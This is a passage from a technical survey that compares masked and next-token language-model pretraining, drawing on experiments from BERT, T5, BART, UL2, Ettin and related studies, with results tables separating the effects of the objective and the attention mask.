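With unlimited data and a network able to represent any distribution, the two objectives would recover the same information about language. An exact next-token model determines every masked prediction through Bayes' rule. Conversely, *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models* (2023) cites a 1974 theorem that consistent masked predictions determine the joint distribution. Differences between real models must therefore come from limited data, size and computation, or from what the network stores in each vector.

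Theory does not give the size of these differences. The bounds contain constants that nobody has measured for large models, and Wang's analysis mostly leaves out the effects of finite pretraining data and the training process. The guarantees also do not cover features that do not help the prediction.

It is also unclear whether scale removes the differences. Larger models predict better, which shrinks every term that depends on $\epsilon$. But in the test by Sana and colleagues, the larger BERT's predictions contradicted each other more than the smaller one's did, and a causal model's vector at "bank" can't include information from the words that follow at any scale. Researchers have to train models that differ only in the objective or only in the attention mask to find out how much each contributes to a gap like the one between 80.5 and 72.8 on GLUE.

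## Experiments that vary the objective and the attention mask separately

A clean test needs four models, one for each combination of next-token or masked prediction with causal or bidirectional attention. If only the objective matters, the two masked models will encode text better than the other two, and if only the attention mask matters, the two bidirectional models will. Masked prediction and bidirectional attention might also each help little without the other. A next-token model with fully bidirectional attention could copy the token it is supposed to predict from its input, so in practice experiments use prefix language modelling instead.

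Researchers came to this design in stages. The earliest experiment changed the objective and the mask together.

### The BERT ablation

In 2018 Devlin and colleagues trained two models with the same size, text, hyperparameters and fine-tuning procedure as the smaller BERT, but without its second pretraining task, on sentence pairs. One model predicted masked tokens with a bidirectional attention mask, and the other predicted next tokens with a causal mask.

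| Model | MNLI | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with its second task | 84.4 | 88.4 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 88.5 |
| Masked prediction only | 83.9 | 84.9 | 86.5 | 92.6 | 87.9 |
| Next-token prediction | 82.1 | 84.3 | 77.5 | 92.1 | 77.8 |
| Next-token prediction, plus a BiLSTM | 82.1 | 84.1 | 75.7 | 91.6 | 84.9 |

In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in SST-2 whether a sentence from a film review is positive. The SQuAD score measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one.

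The masked model beat the next-token model on every task, by margins ranging from 0.5 points on SST-2 to 10.1 on SQuAD. The margin was 9.0 points on MRPC but only 0.6 on QNLI, where BERT's second pretraining task contributed 3.5 points.

The bottom row of the table helps to explain the SQuAD gap. Under a causal mask, each word's vector, which the model uses to mark the answer, contains no information about the text after that word. Devlin and colleagues added a BiLSTM, a network that reads in both directions, on top of the next-token model and trained it during fine-tuning. It recovered 7.1 of the 10.1 points without any pretraining of its own. Most of the SQuAD gap therefore seems to come from the word vectors lacking later context. On MRPC, the BiLSTM lowered the score slightly, so the gap there probably has another cause.

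The ablation changed the objective and the mask together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also changed the number of scored tokens, which should favour the next-token model. The masked model did converge slightly more slowly, but it overtook the next-token model on MNLI almost immediately.

### Two experiments from 2019

In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, the paper that introduced T5, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) tested each objective with each attention mask in a single 12-layer stack. Their models take text as input and produce text as output for every task. For MNLI, the model reads both sentences and writes a word such as "entailment".

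The objective was either to continue a text or to restore missing spans (span corruption), and the mask was either causal throughout or bidirectional over the input. A causal model can do span corruption because the damaged text comes before the missing pieces, so the model can attend to the text on both sides of a gap when it fills it.

| Objective | Attention over the input | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
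|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | causal | 73.8 | 56.5 | 53.8 |
| Span corruption | causal | 74.7 | 55.0 | 61.1 |
| Prefix language modelling | bidirectional | 79.7 | 64.9 | 76.9 |
| Span corruption | bidirectional | 81.8 | 68.1 | 78.9 |

Judging by this experiment alone, the attention mask matters far more than the objective. On GLUE, bidirectional attention added 5.9 points over causal attention when the model was trained to continue text and 7.1 when it was trained on span corruption. Replacing text continuation with span corruption added only 0.9 points with causal attention and 2.1 with bidirectional attention. On SQuAD, bidirectional attention added 23.1 points with text continuation and 17.8 with span corruption.

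The arrangement of layers mattered less. An encoder-decoder that shared parameters between its two stacks was about the same size as the bidirectional model in the table's last row and used about as much computation. It scored 82.8 on GLUE, one point higher than that model.

*BART* (Lewis, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trained models of similar size on the same books and Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned them on both understanding and generation tasks. The masked model scored 90.0 on SQuAD and 83.5 on MNLI, compared with 76.7 and 80.1 for the left-to-right model. The left-to-right model did better on all four generation datasets. On ELI5, which asks for long answers to open questions, it had a perplexity of 21.4, compared with 24.8 for the masked model (lower is better). The gaps on news summaries and dialogue were smaller.

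Lewis and colleagues also trained a permuted model, which predicts a sixth of the tokens one after another in random order. Each prediction can use the tokens predicted before it, unlike in a BERT-style model. The permuted model still scored close to the masked model on every task, with 89.1 on SQuAD, 83.7 on MNLI and a perplexity of 24.0 on ELI5. So masked models' strength at encoding and their weakness at generation after fine-tuning probably don't come from predicting the hidden tokens independently. Both models use context from both sides and are trained to predict only a small number of the tokens.

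### Six variants, up to 6.7 billion parameters

Artetxe and colleagues centered their 2022 study on the difference between bidirectional attention and bidirectional context. They trained 24 models, each on 100 billion tokens of text from books, news and web pages. They trained four of the six variants at five sizes, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They trained the other two, the prefix variant and the one that combines masked prediction with causal attention, only at the two smallest sizes.

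The hybrids in the table resemble CM3 because they predict both next tokens and the hidden 15 percent of tokens. The hybrids and the prefix variant do plain next-token prediction in a tenth of documents. The numbers of scored tokens are approximate and follow from these settings.

| Variant | Attention in pretraining | Scored tokens (billions) | Fine-tuned, 355M | Fine-tuned, 6.7B | Zero-shot, 355M | Zero-shot, 6.7B |
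|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | causal | 100 | 85.8 | 88.6 | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Prefix | bidirectional prefix | 55 | 86.2 | – | 57.1 | – |
| Masked | causal | 15 | 85.2 | – | – | – |
| Masked | bidirectional | 15 | 88.0 | 91.0 | – | – |
| Hybrid | causal | 100 | 85.9 | 88.8 | 56.7 | 67.8 |
| Hybrid | bidirectional prefix | 56 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 55.8 | 67.2 |

The fine-tuned scores are averages over six GLUE tasks, and the zero-shot scores over six multiple-choice tasks, including HellaSwag. The purely masked variants never learned the left-to-right probabilities that these tasks require, so they have no zero-shot average.

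In the 355-million-parameter models, changing only the objective, from next-token to masked prediction under causal attention, lowers the fine-tuned average from 85.8 to 85.2. Changing only the attention, from causal to a bidirectional prefix, raises the average from 85.8 to 86.2. A masked model with bidirectional attention scores 88.0, compared with the roughly 85.6 it would score if these two effects simply added up.

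Each average comes from one pretraining run and the best of twelve fine-tuning settings, so differences of half a point mean little. The 2.8-point gap between the two masked variants is harder to attribute to chance. On MNLI, which has by far the most training data of the six, the gap was 3.3 points.

Artetxe and colleagues conclude that a model has to see bidirectional context in pretraining to learn to make good use of bidirectional attention. Their other measurements suggest that this is because using later words to interpret earlier ones helps a model little in continuing a text but more in filling gaps. When the prefix model predicted the last fifth of each document, using bidirectional rather than causal attention over the first four fifths lowered its perplexity only from 16.05 to 15.88. The masked model with bidirectional attention restored 75.1 percent of hidden words, compared with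 73.4 percent for the one with causal attention.

The causal hybrid has as many scored tokens as the next-token model, and two-sided context for some of them, but it scores about the same (85.9 compared with 85.8, and 88.8 compared with 88.6 at the largest size). So having few scored tokens can't be the only reason a masked model with causal attention does no better than a next-token model.

The fine-tuning gap between the masked bidirectional model and the next-token model was 2.2 points at 355 million parameters and 2.4 at 6.7 billion, so it did not close with scale. At the largest size, most of the gap came from MRPC (5.1 points) and RTE (6.5 points), and it was 1.1 points or less on each of the other four tasks. RTE is the same kind of task as MNLI but has only about 2,500 training examples, and MRPC has about 3,500. RTE scores vary erratically with model size, but the masked model led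 on MRPC at every size, as it had in the BERT ablation. Masked pretraining with bidirectional attention may therefore help most when labelled examples are scarce.

### What next-token models keep

On zero-shot tasks, the next-token model did best at every size from 355 million parameters up and tied with the prefix model at 125 million. Mixing objectives raised perplexity on whole documents, even in larger models. The causal hybrid's perplexity was about 5 percent higher than the next-token model's at both 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters. For the hybrid with a bidirectional prefix, the difference grew from 8 to 12 percent between those sizes.

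Next-token models also did surprisingly well at filling gaps. In an experiment by Artetxe and colleagues, a small masked model proposed 32 candidate words for each gap, and the next-token models scored the whole text with each candidate in place. At 6.7 billion parameters, the next-token model picked the right word 78.0 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for the masked model of the same size.

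When MNLI was run as a prompt, the next-token model got 55.3 percent right and the masked model 54.0 percent. After fine-tuning, the same masked model scored higher, 89.6 to 88.5. So a next-token model can use the text on both sides of a gap if someone supplies a short list of answers and spends the compute to score each one. The masked model's advantage appears when a classifier has to predict the answer from a vector.

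### A disagreement about the mask

Raffel and colleagues found that bidirectional attention without masked prediction raised GLUE scores by 5.9 points, while Artetxe and colleagues found a gain of 0.4. In *UL2*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained decoders with 167 million parameters on about 32 billion tokens and fine-tuned them on SuperGLUE. Next-token prediction with causal attention scored 62.2. Prefix modelling, which still predicts the next token but uses bidirectional attention over the prefix, scored 62.4. Span corruption with bidirectional attention over the input scored 67.7. As in the experiment by Artetxe and colleagues, changing the mask made almost no difference unless the objective changed too.

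On the same benchmark, the model that Raffel and colleagues trained with span corruption and bidirectional attention scored 68.1, almost the same as its counterpart in *UL2*. But their causal next-token model scored 56.5, nearly six points below its counterpart. They may have found a large effect from the attention mask partly because their causal baseline was unusually weak, although the two studies also differ in training details.

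### Architectures and objectives at 5 billion parameters

In another 2022 study, Wang and colleagues asked which models can do new tasks from a prompt. They trained causal decoders, decoders with a bidirectional prefix, and encoder-decoders, each with span corruption and, separately, with a form of left-to-right prediction. The decoders had 4.8 billion parameters and the encoder-decoders 11 billion.

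They tested the models before and after multitask fine-tuning on 13 billion tokens. This fine-tuning trains a model on many tasks written as prompts so that it can handle other tasks without further training. EAI-Eval covers about 30 tasks with one prompt each, and random guessing scores 32.9 on it. T0-Eval covers 11 datasets with several prompts each, and random guessing scores 41.7. Before multitask fine-tuning, every model scored close to random guessing on T0-Eval, so only the EAI-Eval scores are informative at that stage.

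| Architecture | Pretraining objective | EAI-Eval before | EAI-Eval after | T0-Eval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next-token | 44.2 | 50.4 | 51.4 |
| Prefix decoder | prefix | 43.5 | 48.9 | 54.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | prefix | 39.9 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| Causal decoder | span corruption | – | 47.1 | 50.3 |
| Prefix decoder | span corruption | – | 51.0 | 55.2 |
| Encoder-decoder | span corruption | – | 51.3 | 60.6 |

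The causal decoder trained on next-token prediction performs best before multitask fine-tuning, and the encoder-decoder trained with span corruption performs best after it. Wang and colleagues describe these as opposite choices, but the ranking reverses only for models trained with span corruption. The encoder-decoder with prefix pretraining ranked last both before and after fine-tuning, although it had more than twice as many parameters as the decoders.

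After multitask fine-tuning, the value of span corruption also depended on attention. Compared with next-token training, it lowered the causal decoder's EAI-Eval score by 3.3 points but raised the prefix decoder's by 2.1 and the encoder-decoder's by 7.1. The order was the same on T0-Eval, where the causal decoder lost 1.1 points and the other two gained 1.2 and 14.8. Artetxe and colleagues found the same pattern with different tasks and a different kind of fine-tuning.

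Before multitask fine-tuning there was no such dependence. The models trained with span corruption have no scores from the end of pretraining, but Wang and colleagues tested them halfway through, after 84 billion tokens. The causal decoder scored 42.4 with next-token prediction and 37.8 with span corruption. The prefix decoder scored 42.2 with prefix modelling and 37.7 with span corruption. Changing the objective made a difference of about 4.5 points under either mask, while changing the mask made a difference of at most 0.2.

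Some of the causal decoder's strength on EAI-Eval comes from particular tasks. Wang and colleagues single out LAMBADA, a pure next-token prediction task in which the model has to produce the last word of a passage.

### Changing the objective partway through

If one model is best for prompting and another for multitask fine-tuning, a developer might need two pretraining runs. Wang and colleagues tested whether a short second stage of training could convert one model into the other. Causal and prefix decoders have the same parameters, so converting between them only requires changing the attention mask and training further on the new objective.

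A prefix decoder that had trained on span corruption for 168 billion tokens needed another 105 billion tokens of causal next-token prediction to match the loss of a next-token model trained from scratch for 168 billion, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Conversion in the opposite direction was faster. A next-token model needed about 51 billion tokens of span corruption with a bidirectional prefix to match a model trained that way from the start, a speed-up of 3.3 times. A developer who trains the next-token model first can therefore produce both models with 1.3 times the tokens needed for one.

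Wang and colleagues do not explain why one direction is so much faster. One possible reason is that the next-token model had learned more by the time of the switch, because its training loss covers more than five times as many predictions on the same text.

They then checked whether the new objective was necessary, or whether the new mask would have been enough. All three models in this test had 219 billion tokens of pretraining, followed by multitask fine-tuning:

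| Pretraining | Mask in multitask fine-tuning | EAI-Eval | T0-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token throughout | causal | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Next-token throughout | bidirectional over the input | 52.3 | 52.0 |
| Next-token, then 51 billion tokens of span corruption | bidirectional over the input | 52.3 | 54.9 |

Wang and colleagues found no meaningful change from switching the mask alone. Training on span corruption as well added 2.9 points on T0-Eval, which brought the model to within 0.3 points of one trained on span corruption from the start. On EAI-Eval, the added training gave no improvement over switching the mask alone.

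### Does a new mask help, hurt or do nothing?

Other researchers got very different results from the same switch. In Artetxe and colleagues' experiments, the 6.7-billion-parameter next-token model averaged 88.6 when they fine-tuned it with its original causal mask and 80.3 when they made its attention bidirectional. The masked model's average fell from 91.0 to 82.6 when they gave it a causal mask. Devlin and colleagues also found that removing the causal mask made their next-token model worse, so they kept it for fine-tuning.

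The drop in score from switching to bidirectional attention depended on the objective. At 355 million parameters, the switch lowered the next-token model's score by 8.7 points, the causal hybrid's by 3.4, and that of the masked model with causal attention by only 0.1. All three had trained with a causal mask, so unfamiliarity with bidirectional attention cannot fully explain the drops. Perhaps next-token training, which makes the vector at almost every position predict the following token, makes those vectors depend more on the causal mask.

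In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained causal decoders with next-token prediction on about 1.6 trillion tokens, at five sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned them on more than 1,800 tasks. Allowing bidirectional attention over the input during instruction tuning raised the zero-shot average at every size, by 2.3 to 6.4 points. In few-shot evaluation, where the prompt includes a few worked examples, it helped at four of the five sizes.

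The amount of fine-tuning could explain why the results differ:

| Study | Largest model tested | Training after the switch | Change from the new mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artetxe and colleagues | 6.7B | one task at a time, 2,000 to 124,000 updates of at most 64 examples | −8.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 4.8B | 13 billion tokens of mixed tasks | +1.0 on EAI-Eval, −0.1 on T0-Eval |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | 8B | about 195 million examples of mixed tasks | +4.8 zero-shot, +3.5 few-shot |

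The 195 million examples contain more text than Wang and colleagues used if the average example is longer than 67 tokens, which is very likely for tasks written as prompts. A next-token model may need to relearn how to combine information under the new mask, and a few thousand updates on a small dataset may not be enough. The studies also differ in their tasks, pretraining and method of reading out the answer, and none varied only the amount of fine-tuning.

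### Encoder-decoders in 2025

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' main aim in the 2025 study was to compare these decoders with encoder-decoders, which they call RedLLM. They trained the encoder-decoders with prefix language modelling, on sequences with 1,024 tokens of input and 1,024 tokens to predict. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared models with similar numbers of parameters, so the encoder-decoders needed about half as much computation as the decoders. The table shows zero-shot averages.

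| Size | Encoder-decoder, before tuning | Decoder, before tuning | Encoder-decoder, after tuning | Decoder, after tuning | Decoder with bidirectional input, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 18.1 | 21.1 | 31.2 | 30.0 | 33.7 |
| 1B | 18.8 | 24.4 | 48.6 | 43.7 | 50.1 |
| 2B | 19.4 | 26.3 | 50.2 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| 4B | 19.4 | 28.1 | 55.6 | 54.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B | 20.0 | 31.1 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 63.0 |

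Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders were far behind the ordinary decoders and barely improved with size. Afterwards they did better than the decoders at four of the five sizes, and at three of the five in few-shot tests. They had a clear advantage at a given amount of computation per answer.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues describe the earlier findings of Wang and colleagues as similar to their own, but the encoder-decoder that won in the earlier study was trained with span corruption. RedLLM's counterpart in that study is the encoder-decoder with prefix pretraining. After multitask fine-tuning, it scored 44.2 on EAI-Eval while the causal decoder scored 50.4, so the two studies disagree about this combination of architecture and objective.

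Wang and colleagues' intermediate results give little support to the idea that longer pretraining explains the difference, even though RedLLM processed almost ten times as much text. When they doubled pretraining from 84 to 168 billion tokens, their prefix encoder-decoder's score rose from 43.2 to 44.2 on EAI-Eval after multitask fine-tuning and fell from 46.5 to 45.8 on T0-Eval. Another doubling or two at that rate would not have closed the gap, though a much longer run might behave differently.

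The design of the models may matter more. RedLLM uses newer position encodings that continue from the encoder's input to the decoder's output, and extra normalisation to keep training stable. It also used a fixed split between input and output, whereas Wang and colleagues chose the split at random. Finally, it had more instruction tuning, which could have taught it to use its encoder in ways that prefix pretraining had not. Nobody has tested these explanations separately.

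RedLLM shows that an encoder-decoder can do well after tuning without any masked pretraining. But the last column of the table suggests that its advantage over the ordinary decoder came mainly from bidirectional attention over the input. When the decoder also had bidirectional attention over the input, it outperformed the encoder-decoder at every size, though it needed more computation.

Before tuning, the 8-billion-parameter encoder-decoder and the 4-billion-parameter decoder had comparable perplexities when they predicted the second half of a text from the first. Yet the encoder-decoder scored 20.0 on zero-shot tasks and the decoder 28.1. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues suspect that next-token pretraining resembles the evaluation more closely, and that their prompting method did not suit the encoder-decoder. Low zero-shot scores before tuning are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned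 less about language.

### Tokens seen and tokens scored

Like Wang and colleagues, Artetxe and colleagues matched the amount of text rather than the number of scored tokens, which they list as a limitation. The number of scored tokens can affect the results about as much as the factors under study.

The best evidence comes from *ELECTRA* (2020), which keeps bidirectional attention fixed and varies the loss. In its experiments, a small masked model replaces 15 percent of the tokens with plausible guesses, and the main model takes the result as input. The main model averaged 82.4 on GLUE when trained to recover the original tokens only at the replaced positions, and 84.3 when trained to predict the original token at every position. The paper's own method, which trains the model to classify each token as original or replaced, averaged 82.4 with a loss on 15 percent of the tokens and 85.0 with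 a loss on all of them.

Scoring every token thus added about two points or more, similar to the 2.2 points that separated masked and next-token models in Artetxe and colleagues' fine-tuning results at 355 million parameters. The comparison is rough, because at most of the extra positions the model only has to recognise that a visible token is correct. But it suggests that the masked models' advantage in fine-tuning would have been larger if they had been trained with as many scored tokens as the next-token models.

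For generation it may instead exaggerate the advantage of next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues' checkpoints allow a partial check, because their prefix decoder had about 84 billion scored tokens at the end of pretraining, as many as the causal decoder had halfway through. At those points the prefix decoder scored 43.5 on EAI-Eval and the causal decoder 42.4. The causal decoder was therefore 1.1 points behind with equal numbers of scored tokens, although it was 0.7 points ahead with equal text. Its lead seems to come from efficiency, since it gets twice as many scored predictions from the same computation.

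### Dividing the credit

Four of these studies report enough scores to estimate the effect of each change within a single stack of layers. In the table, "masked" includes span corruption, and the left-to-right objectives are next-token prediction with causal attention and prefix modelling with bidirectional attention. All scores were measured after some form of fine-tuning.

| Study and test | Bidirectional attention, left-to-right objective | Bidirectional attention, masked objective | Masked objective, causal attention | Masked objective, bidirectional attention |
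|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raffel and colleagues, GLUE | +5.9 | +7.1 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
| Artetxe and colleagues, GLUE tasks, 355M | +0.4 | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Tay and colleagues, SuperGLUE | +0.2 | – | – | +5.2 |
| Wang and colleagues, EAI-Eval | −1.5 | +3.9 | −3.3 | +2.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, T0-Eval | +2.6 | +4.9 | −1.1 | +1.2 |

In every row with four entries, bidirectional attention and a masked objective each help more when combined with the other. Under causal attention, masked training helps little or not at all. Much of the advantage on fine-tuned classification that people attribute to "masked language modelling" therefore comes from combining the two. The effect of bidirectional attention alone is less certain, with estimates ranging from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 5.9. The 2025 results suggest that long instruction tuning can provide some of the benefit of masked pretraining.

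Marking answers in a passage depends more on the attention mask. In Raffel and colleagues' experiment, bidirectional attention added 23.1 points on SQuAD even without span corruption, and in the BERT ablation, a bidirectional network with no pretraining closed most of the gap after fine-tuning. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) also reports its largest gap on question answering, although its causally pretrained models matched the masked ones at classifying single tokens.

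For left-to-right generation without fine-tuning, the objective matters most. Changing the objective moved Wang and colleagues' halfway scores by about 4.5 points, while changing the mask moved them by 0.2 points or less. The effect is starker in perplexity on ordinary web text, which in Tay and colleagues' decoders was about 10.5 with next-token prediction, 12.7 with prefix modelling and 37 with span corruption. Span corruption's higher perplexity must come partly from its smaller number of scored tokens. But a model trained only to fill short gaps has also never been trained to continue a text, and bidirectional attention cannot make up for that.

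## Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

The factorial experiments separate the objective from the attention mask, but most of them trained each model briefly by current standards and tested it on a handful of tasks. In 2025, two research groups gave up that separation to work at a larger scale. Each trained BERT-style and GPT-style models with the same layers on the same text. The two kinds of model differ in both objective and attention mask, so neither study can isolate the effect of either one.

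Both groups also trained models on one objective and then switched them to the other. They reached opposite conclusions about whether this produces a good encoder.

### The Ettin models

*Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ettin, a suite with a pair of models at each of six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair has an encoder trained on masked prediction with bidirectional attention and a decoder trained on next-token prediction with causal attention, with everything else kept the same.

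Most of the models trained on about 2 trillion tokens, in three phases. The first 1.7 trillion were mainly web text and code, the next 250 billion were better filtered and came in longer sequences, and the last 50 billion came from the best sources. The encoders trained with 30 percent of their tokens hidden in the first two phases and 15 percent in the last. Weller and colleagues lacked the computing time to train the 1-billion-parameter pair on as much text, so it trained on about 667 billion tokens, a third as many.

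The recipe comes from ModernBERT, an encoder, but comparisons with other groups' models suggest that it worked for the decoders too. The 1B decoder averaged 59.0 on ten zero-shot tasks, compared with 56.6 for Meta's Llama 3.2 at a similar size. The 150M encoder averaged 88.9 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 for ModernBERT.

In the table, the MNLI score is accuracy after fine-tuning. The MS MARCO score is nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear near the top of the first ten results. The generative score is the average over the ten zero-shot tasks, which include HellaSwag. The encoders performed these tasks by filling in mask tokens at the end of the prompt.

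| Size | MNLI, encoder | MNLI, decoder | MS MARCO, encoder | MS MARCO, decoder | Generative, encoder | Generative, decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 30.9 | 29.1 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 35.1 | 32.9 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 38.2 | 36.1 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 40.0 | 37.7 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 42.2 | 39.9 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
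| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 43.4 | 41.7 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

At every size, the encoder scored higher on MNLI and MS MARCO, and the decoder scored higher on the generative average. These differences were large enough to make up for having far fewer parameters. The 150M encoder scored 89.2 on MNLI, a point more than the 400M decoder, and tied with it on MS MARCO. The 400M decoder beat the 1B encoder on the generative tasks by 2.4 points.

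On MNLI, the encoder's lead is 1.9 points in both the smallest and largest pairs and peaks at 3.6 points in the 150M pair. The decoder's lead on generative tasks grows with each increase in model size, from 1.3 points to 8.3. The last increase, to 1B, is hard to interpret because that pair was trained on much less text.

Each score comes from a single pretraining run, but the same ranking at six sizes is unlikely to be chance.

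### Fifty billion tokens on the other objective

Weller and colleagues then trained each finished model for another 50 billion tokens on the opposite objective. The 1B pair again got a third as many tokens. The decoders switched to masked next-token prediction with 15 percent of the tokens hidden, and the encoders switched to ordinary next-token prediction. The text was the high-quality mix from the last phase of pretraining. Below, a "converted decoder" is a model that began as a decoder, and likewise for a "converted encoder."

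| Model | MNLI, 400M | MNLI, 1B | MS MARCO, 400M | MS MARCO, 1B | Generative, 400M | Generative, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 91.3 | 91.8 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 50.7 |
| Converted decoder | 87.6 | 89.0 | 41.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 | 52.5 |
| Converted encoder | 89.4 | 90.5 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 49.1 | 52.2 |
| Decoder | 88.2 | 89.9 | 39.9 | 41.7 | 53.1 | 59.0 |

On MNLI, masked training did not help the decoders. The converted decoders scored within half a point of the originals up to 150M and slightly below them at the two largest sizes. On MS MARCO, the same training closed at least 65 percent of the gap between decoders and encoders at every size. The encoder led by 42.2 to 41.4 at 400M, but by only 0.1 points at 1B.

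In Weller and colleagues' results, the converted encoders beat the converted decoders on MNLI at all six sizes, by 1.0 to 1.9 points, even though the encoders had just trained on 50 billion tokens of next-token prediction and the decoders on 50 billion tokens of masked prediction. The long first stage of training therefore mattered more for MNLI than the short second one. The second stage mattered more on MS MARCO, where the converted encoders scored close to ordinary decoders or below them.

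On the generative tasks, the converted encoders scored about the same as the decoders up to 68M parameters. They trailed by 2.6 points at 150M, 4.0 at 400M and 6.8 at 1B. The 1B encoder was trained on fewer tokens during conversion, which may account for part of its gap, but the gap was already widening at smaller sizes.

### What the generative average hides

Encoders did better than decoders on some of the ten tasks. On ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions from school exams, the 400M encoder scored 35.6 and the 400M decoder 33.6. Encoders also led at every smaller size, although those scores are hard to interpret. Guessing among four options would give about 25, and the smallest encoder scored 28.3 and the smallest decoder 21.3. At 1B the decoder led, 39.7 to 37.3.

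Weller and colleagues also count SciQ, another set of science questions, as a task where encoders win, but this seems to be a mistake. In their table of decoder results, the 400M decoder scores 91.8 on SciQ and 45.5 on Social IQA, a test of social common sense. In the table that compares all the models, the two scores are swapped. With the swap corrected, the decoder beats the encoder on SciQ by 91.8 to 65.6.

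That correction helps to show where the decoders' advantage lies. At 1B, three tasks make up almost three quarters of the gap in the average:

| Task | Encoder | Converted encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 64.5 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| TriviaQA | 7.6 | 13.1 | 29.3 |
| HellaSwag | 52.3 | 52.5 | 62.9 |

A short period of next-token training brought the encoder almost level with the decoder on SciQ, so its low score there probably reflects the way it had to give its answers. The same training barely helped on HellaSwag and helped only a little on TriviaQA, where the model has to write out the answer to a factual question. On those two tasks, it seems more likely that the encoder had not learned what it needed, or had not learned it in a form that left-to-right prediction could use.

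At the 1B size, the converted encoder and the decoder each did better on one of two harder tests. On the MMLU exam questions, the converted encoder scored 37.0 and the decoder 27.0, barely above the 25 expected from guessing. On GSM8k, where the model writes out solutions to school mathematics problems, the decoder scored 32.0 and the converted encoder 18.9. The converted encoder had also trained on about 17 billion more tokens of high-quality text, so that extra data, rather than masked training, may explain its MMLU lead.

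Weller and colleagues also used the suite for a small study of gender bias. When the models had to supply a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, the encoders chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often than the decoders, though both favoured male ones. The models were trained on the same text, so the training method affected which of its patterns they reproduced.

### A second comparison, with 38 models

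The other large study is *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (ICLR 2026). Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues trained 38 models with 210 million, 610 million or 1 billion parameters. The standard run was 42,000 steps, or 100 billion tokens of educational web text, one twentieth as many tokens as most Ettin models were trained on.

The study makes up for this in testing, with more than 15,000 fine-tuning runs. For each model and dataset, the group tried six learning rates and repeated the procedure with five random seeds. There were three datasets for each of four kinds of task: sentence classification (including MNLI), token tagging (marking names of people, places and organisations), question answering (including SQuAD) and retrieval (including MS MARCO). Here are the averages, with 40 percent of the tokens hidden in masked training:

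| Size | Objective | Classification | Tagging | Question answering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210M | masked | 84.9 | 92.1 | 49.4 | 75.8 |
| 210M | next-token | 82.8 | 92.2 | 39.3 | 72.8 |
| 610M | masked | 87.0 | 92.2 | 62.8 | 79.6 |
| 610M | next-token | 83.6 | 92.7 | 42.1 | 76.2 |
| 1B | masked | 88.2 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 80.0 |
| 1B | next-token | 82.7 | 92.5 | 44.5 | 78.7 |

Masked training did clearly better than next-token training on classification and question answering. Its lead on classification grew with model size, from 2.1 points to 5.5, while its lead on retrieval shrank from 3.0 points to 1.3. The two objectives were level on tagging, though the next-token model was half a point ahead at 610M parameters.

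Much of the large gap in question answering comes from one dataset, ReCoRD, in which the model picks the entity that completes a sentence about a news passage. At 610M, the masked model scored 39.9 on it and the next-token model scored 0.4, which suggests that its fine-tuning failed. On SQuAD the gap was 8.3 points (77.8 to 69.4), close to the 10.1 points in the BERT ablation.

One practical advantage of next-token models was that their scores after fine-tuning varied less with the learning rate, so a developer who can't try six learning rates is less likely to end up with a bad one.

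### Fast early progress

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. At 610M, the next-token model was well ahead at first, and the masked model overtook it later:

| Text processed (billion tokens) | Classification, masked | Classification, next-token | Retrieval, masked | Retrieval, next-token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 | 68.2 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 47.8 |
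| 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 65.2 |
| 23.7 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| 47.5 | 85.6 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| 94.9 | 86.4 | 83.5 | 79.3 | 76.1 |

Question answering followed the same pattern as classification, and the two models performed equally well at about 24 billion training tokens. On tagging, the next-token model stayed ahead until the end of training.

The obvious explanation for next-token training's head start is that it scores every token, while masked prediction at this rate scores only 40 percent. After 11.9 billion tokens of text, the masked model had made about 4.7 billion scored predictions, as many as the next-token model had made after 4.7 billion tokens. At these checkpoints, the masked and next-token models scored 72.5 and 73.6 on classification, 89.4 and 89.5 on tagging, 27.9 and 26.9 on question answering, and 54.5 and 47.8 on retrieval. With equal numbers of scored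 tokens, next-token training has no general head start, and it is behind on retrieval. However, the masked model needed two and a half times as much text and computation to make the same number of scored predictions.

### How many tokens to hide

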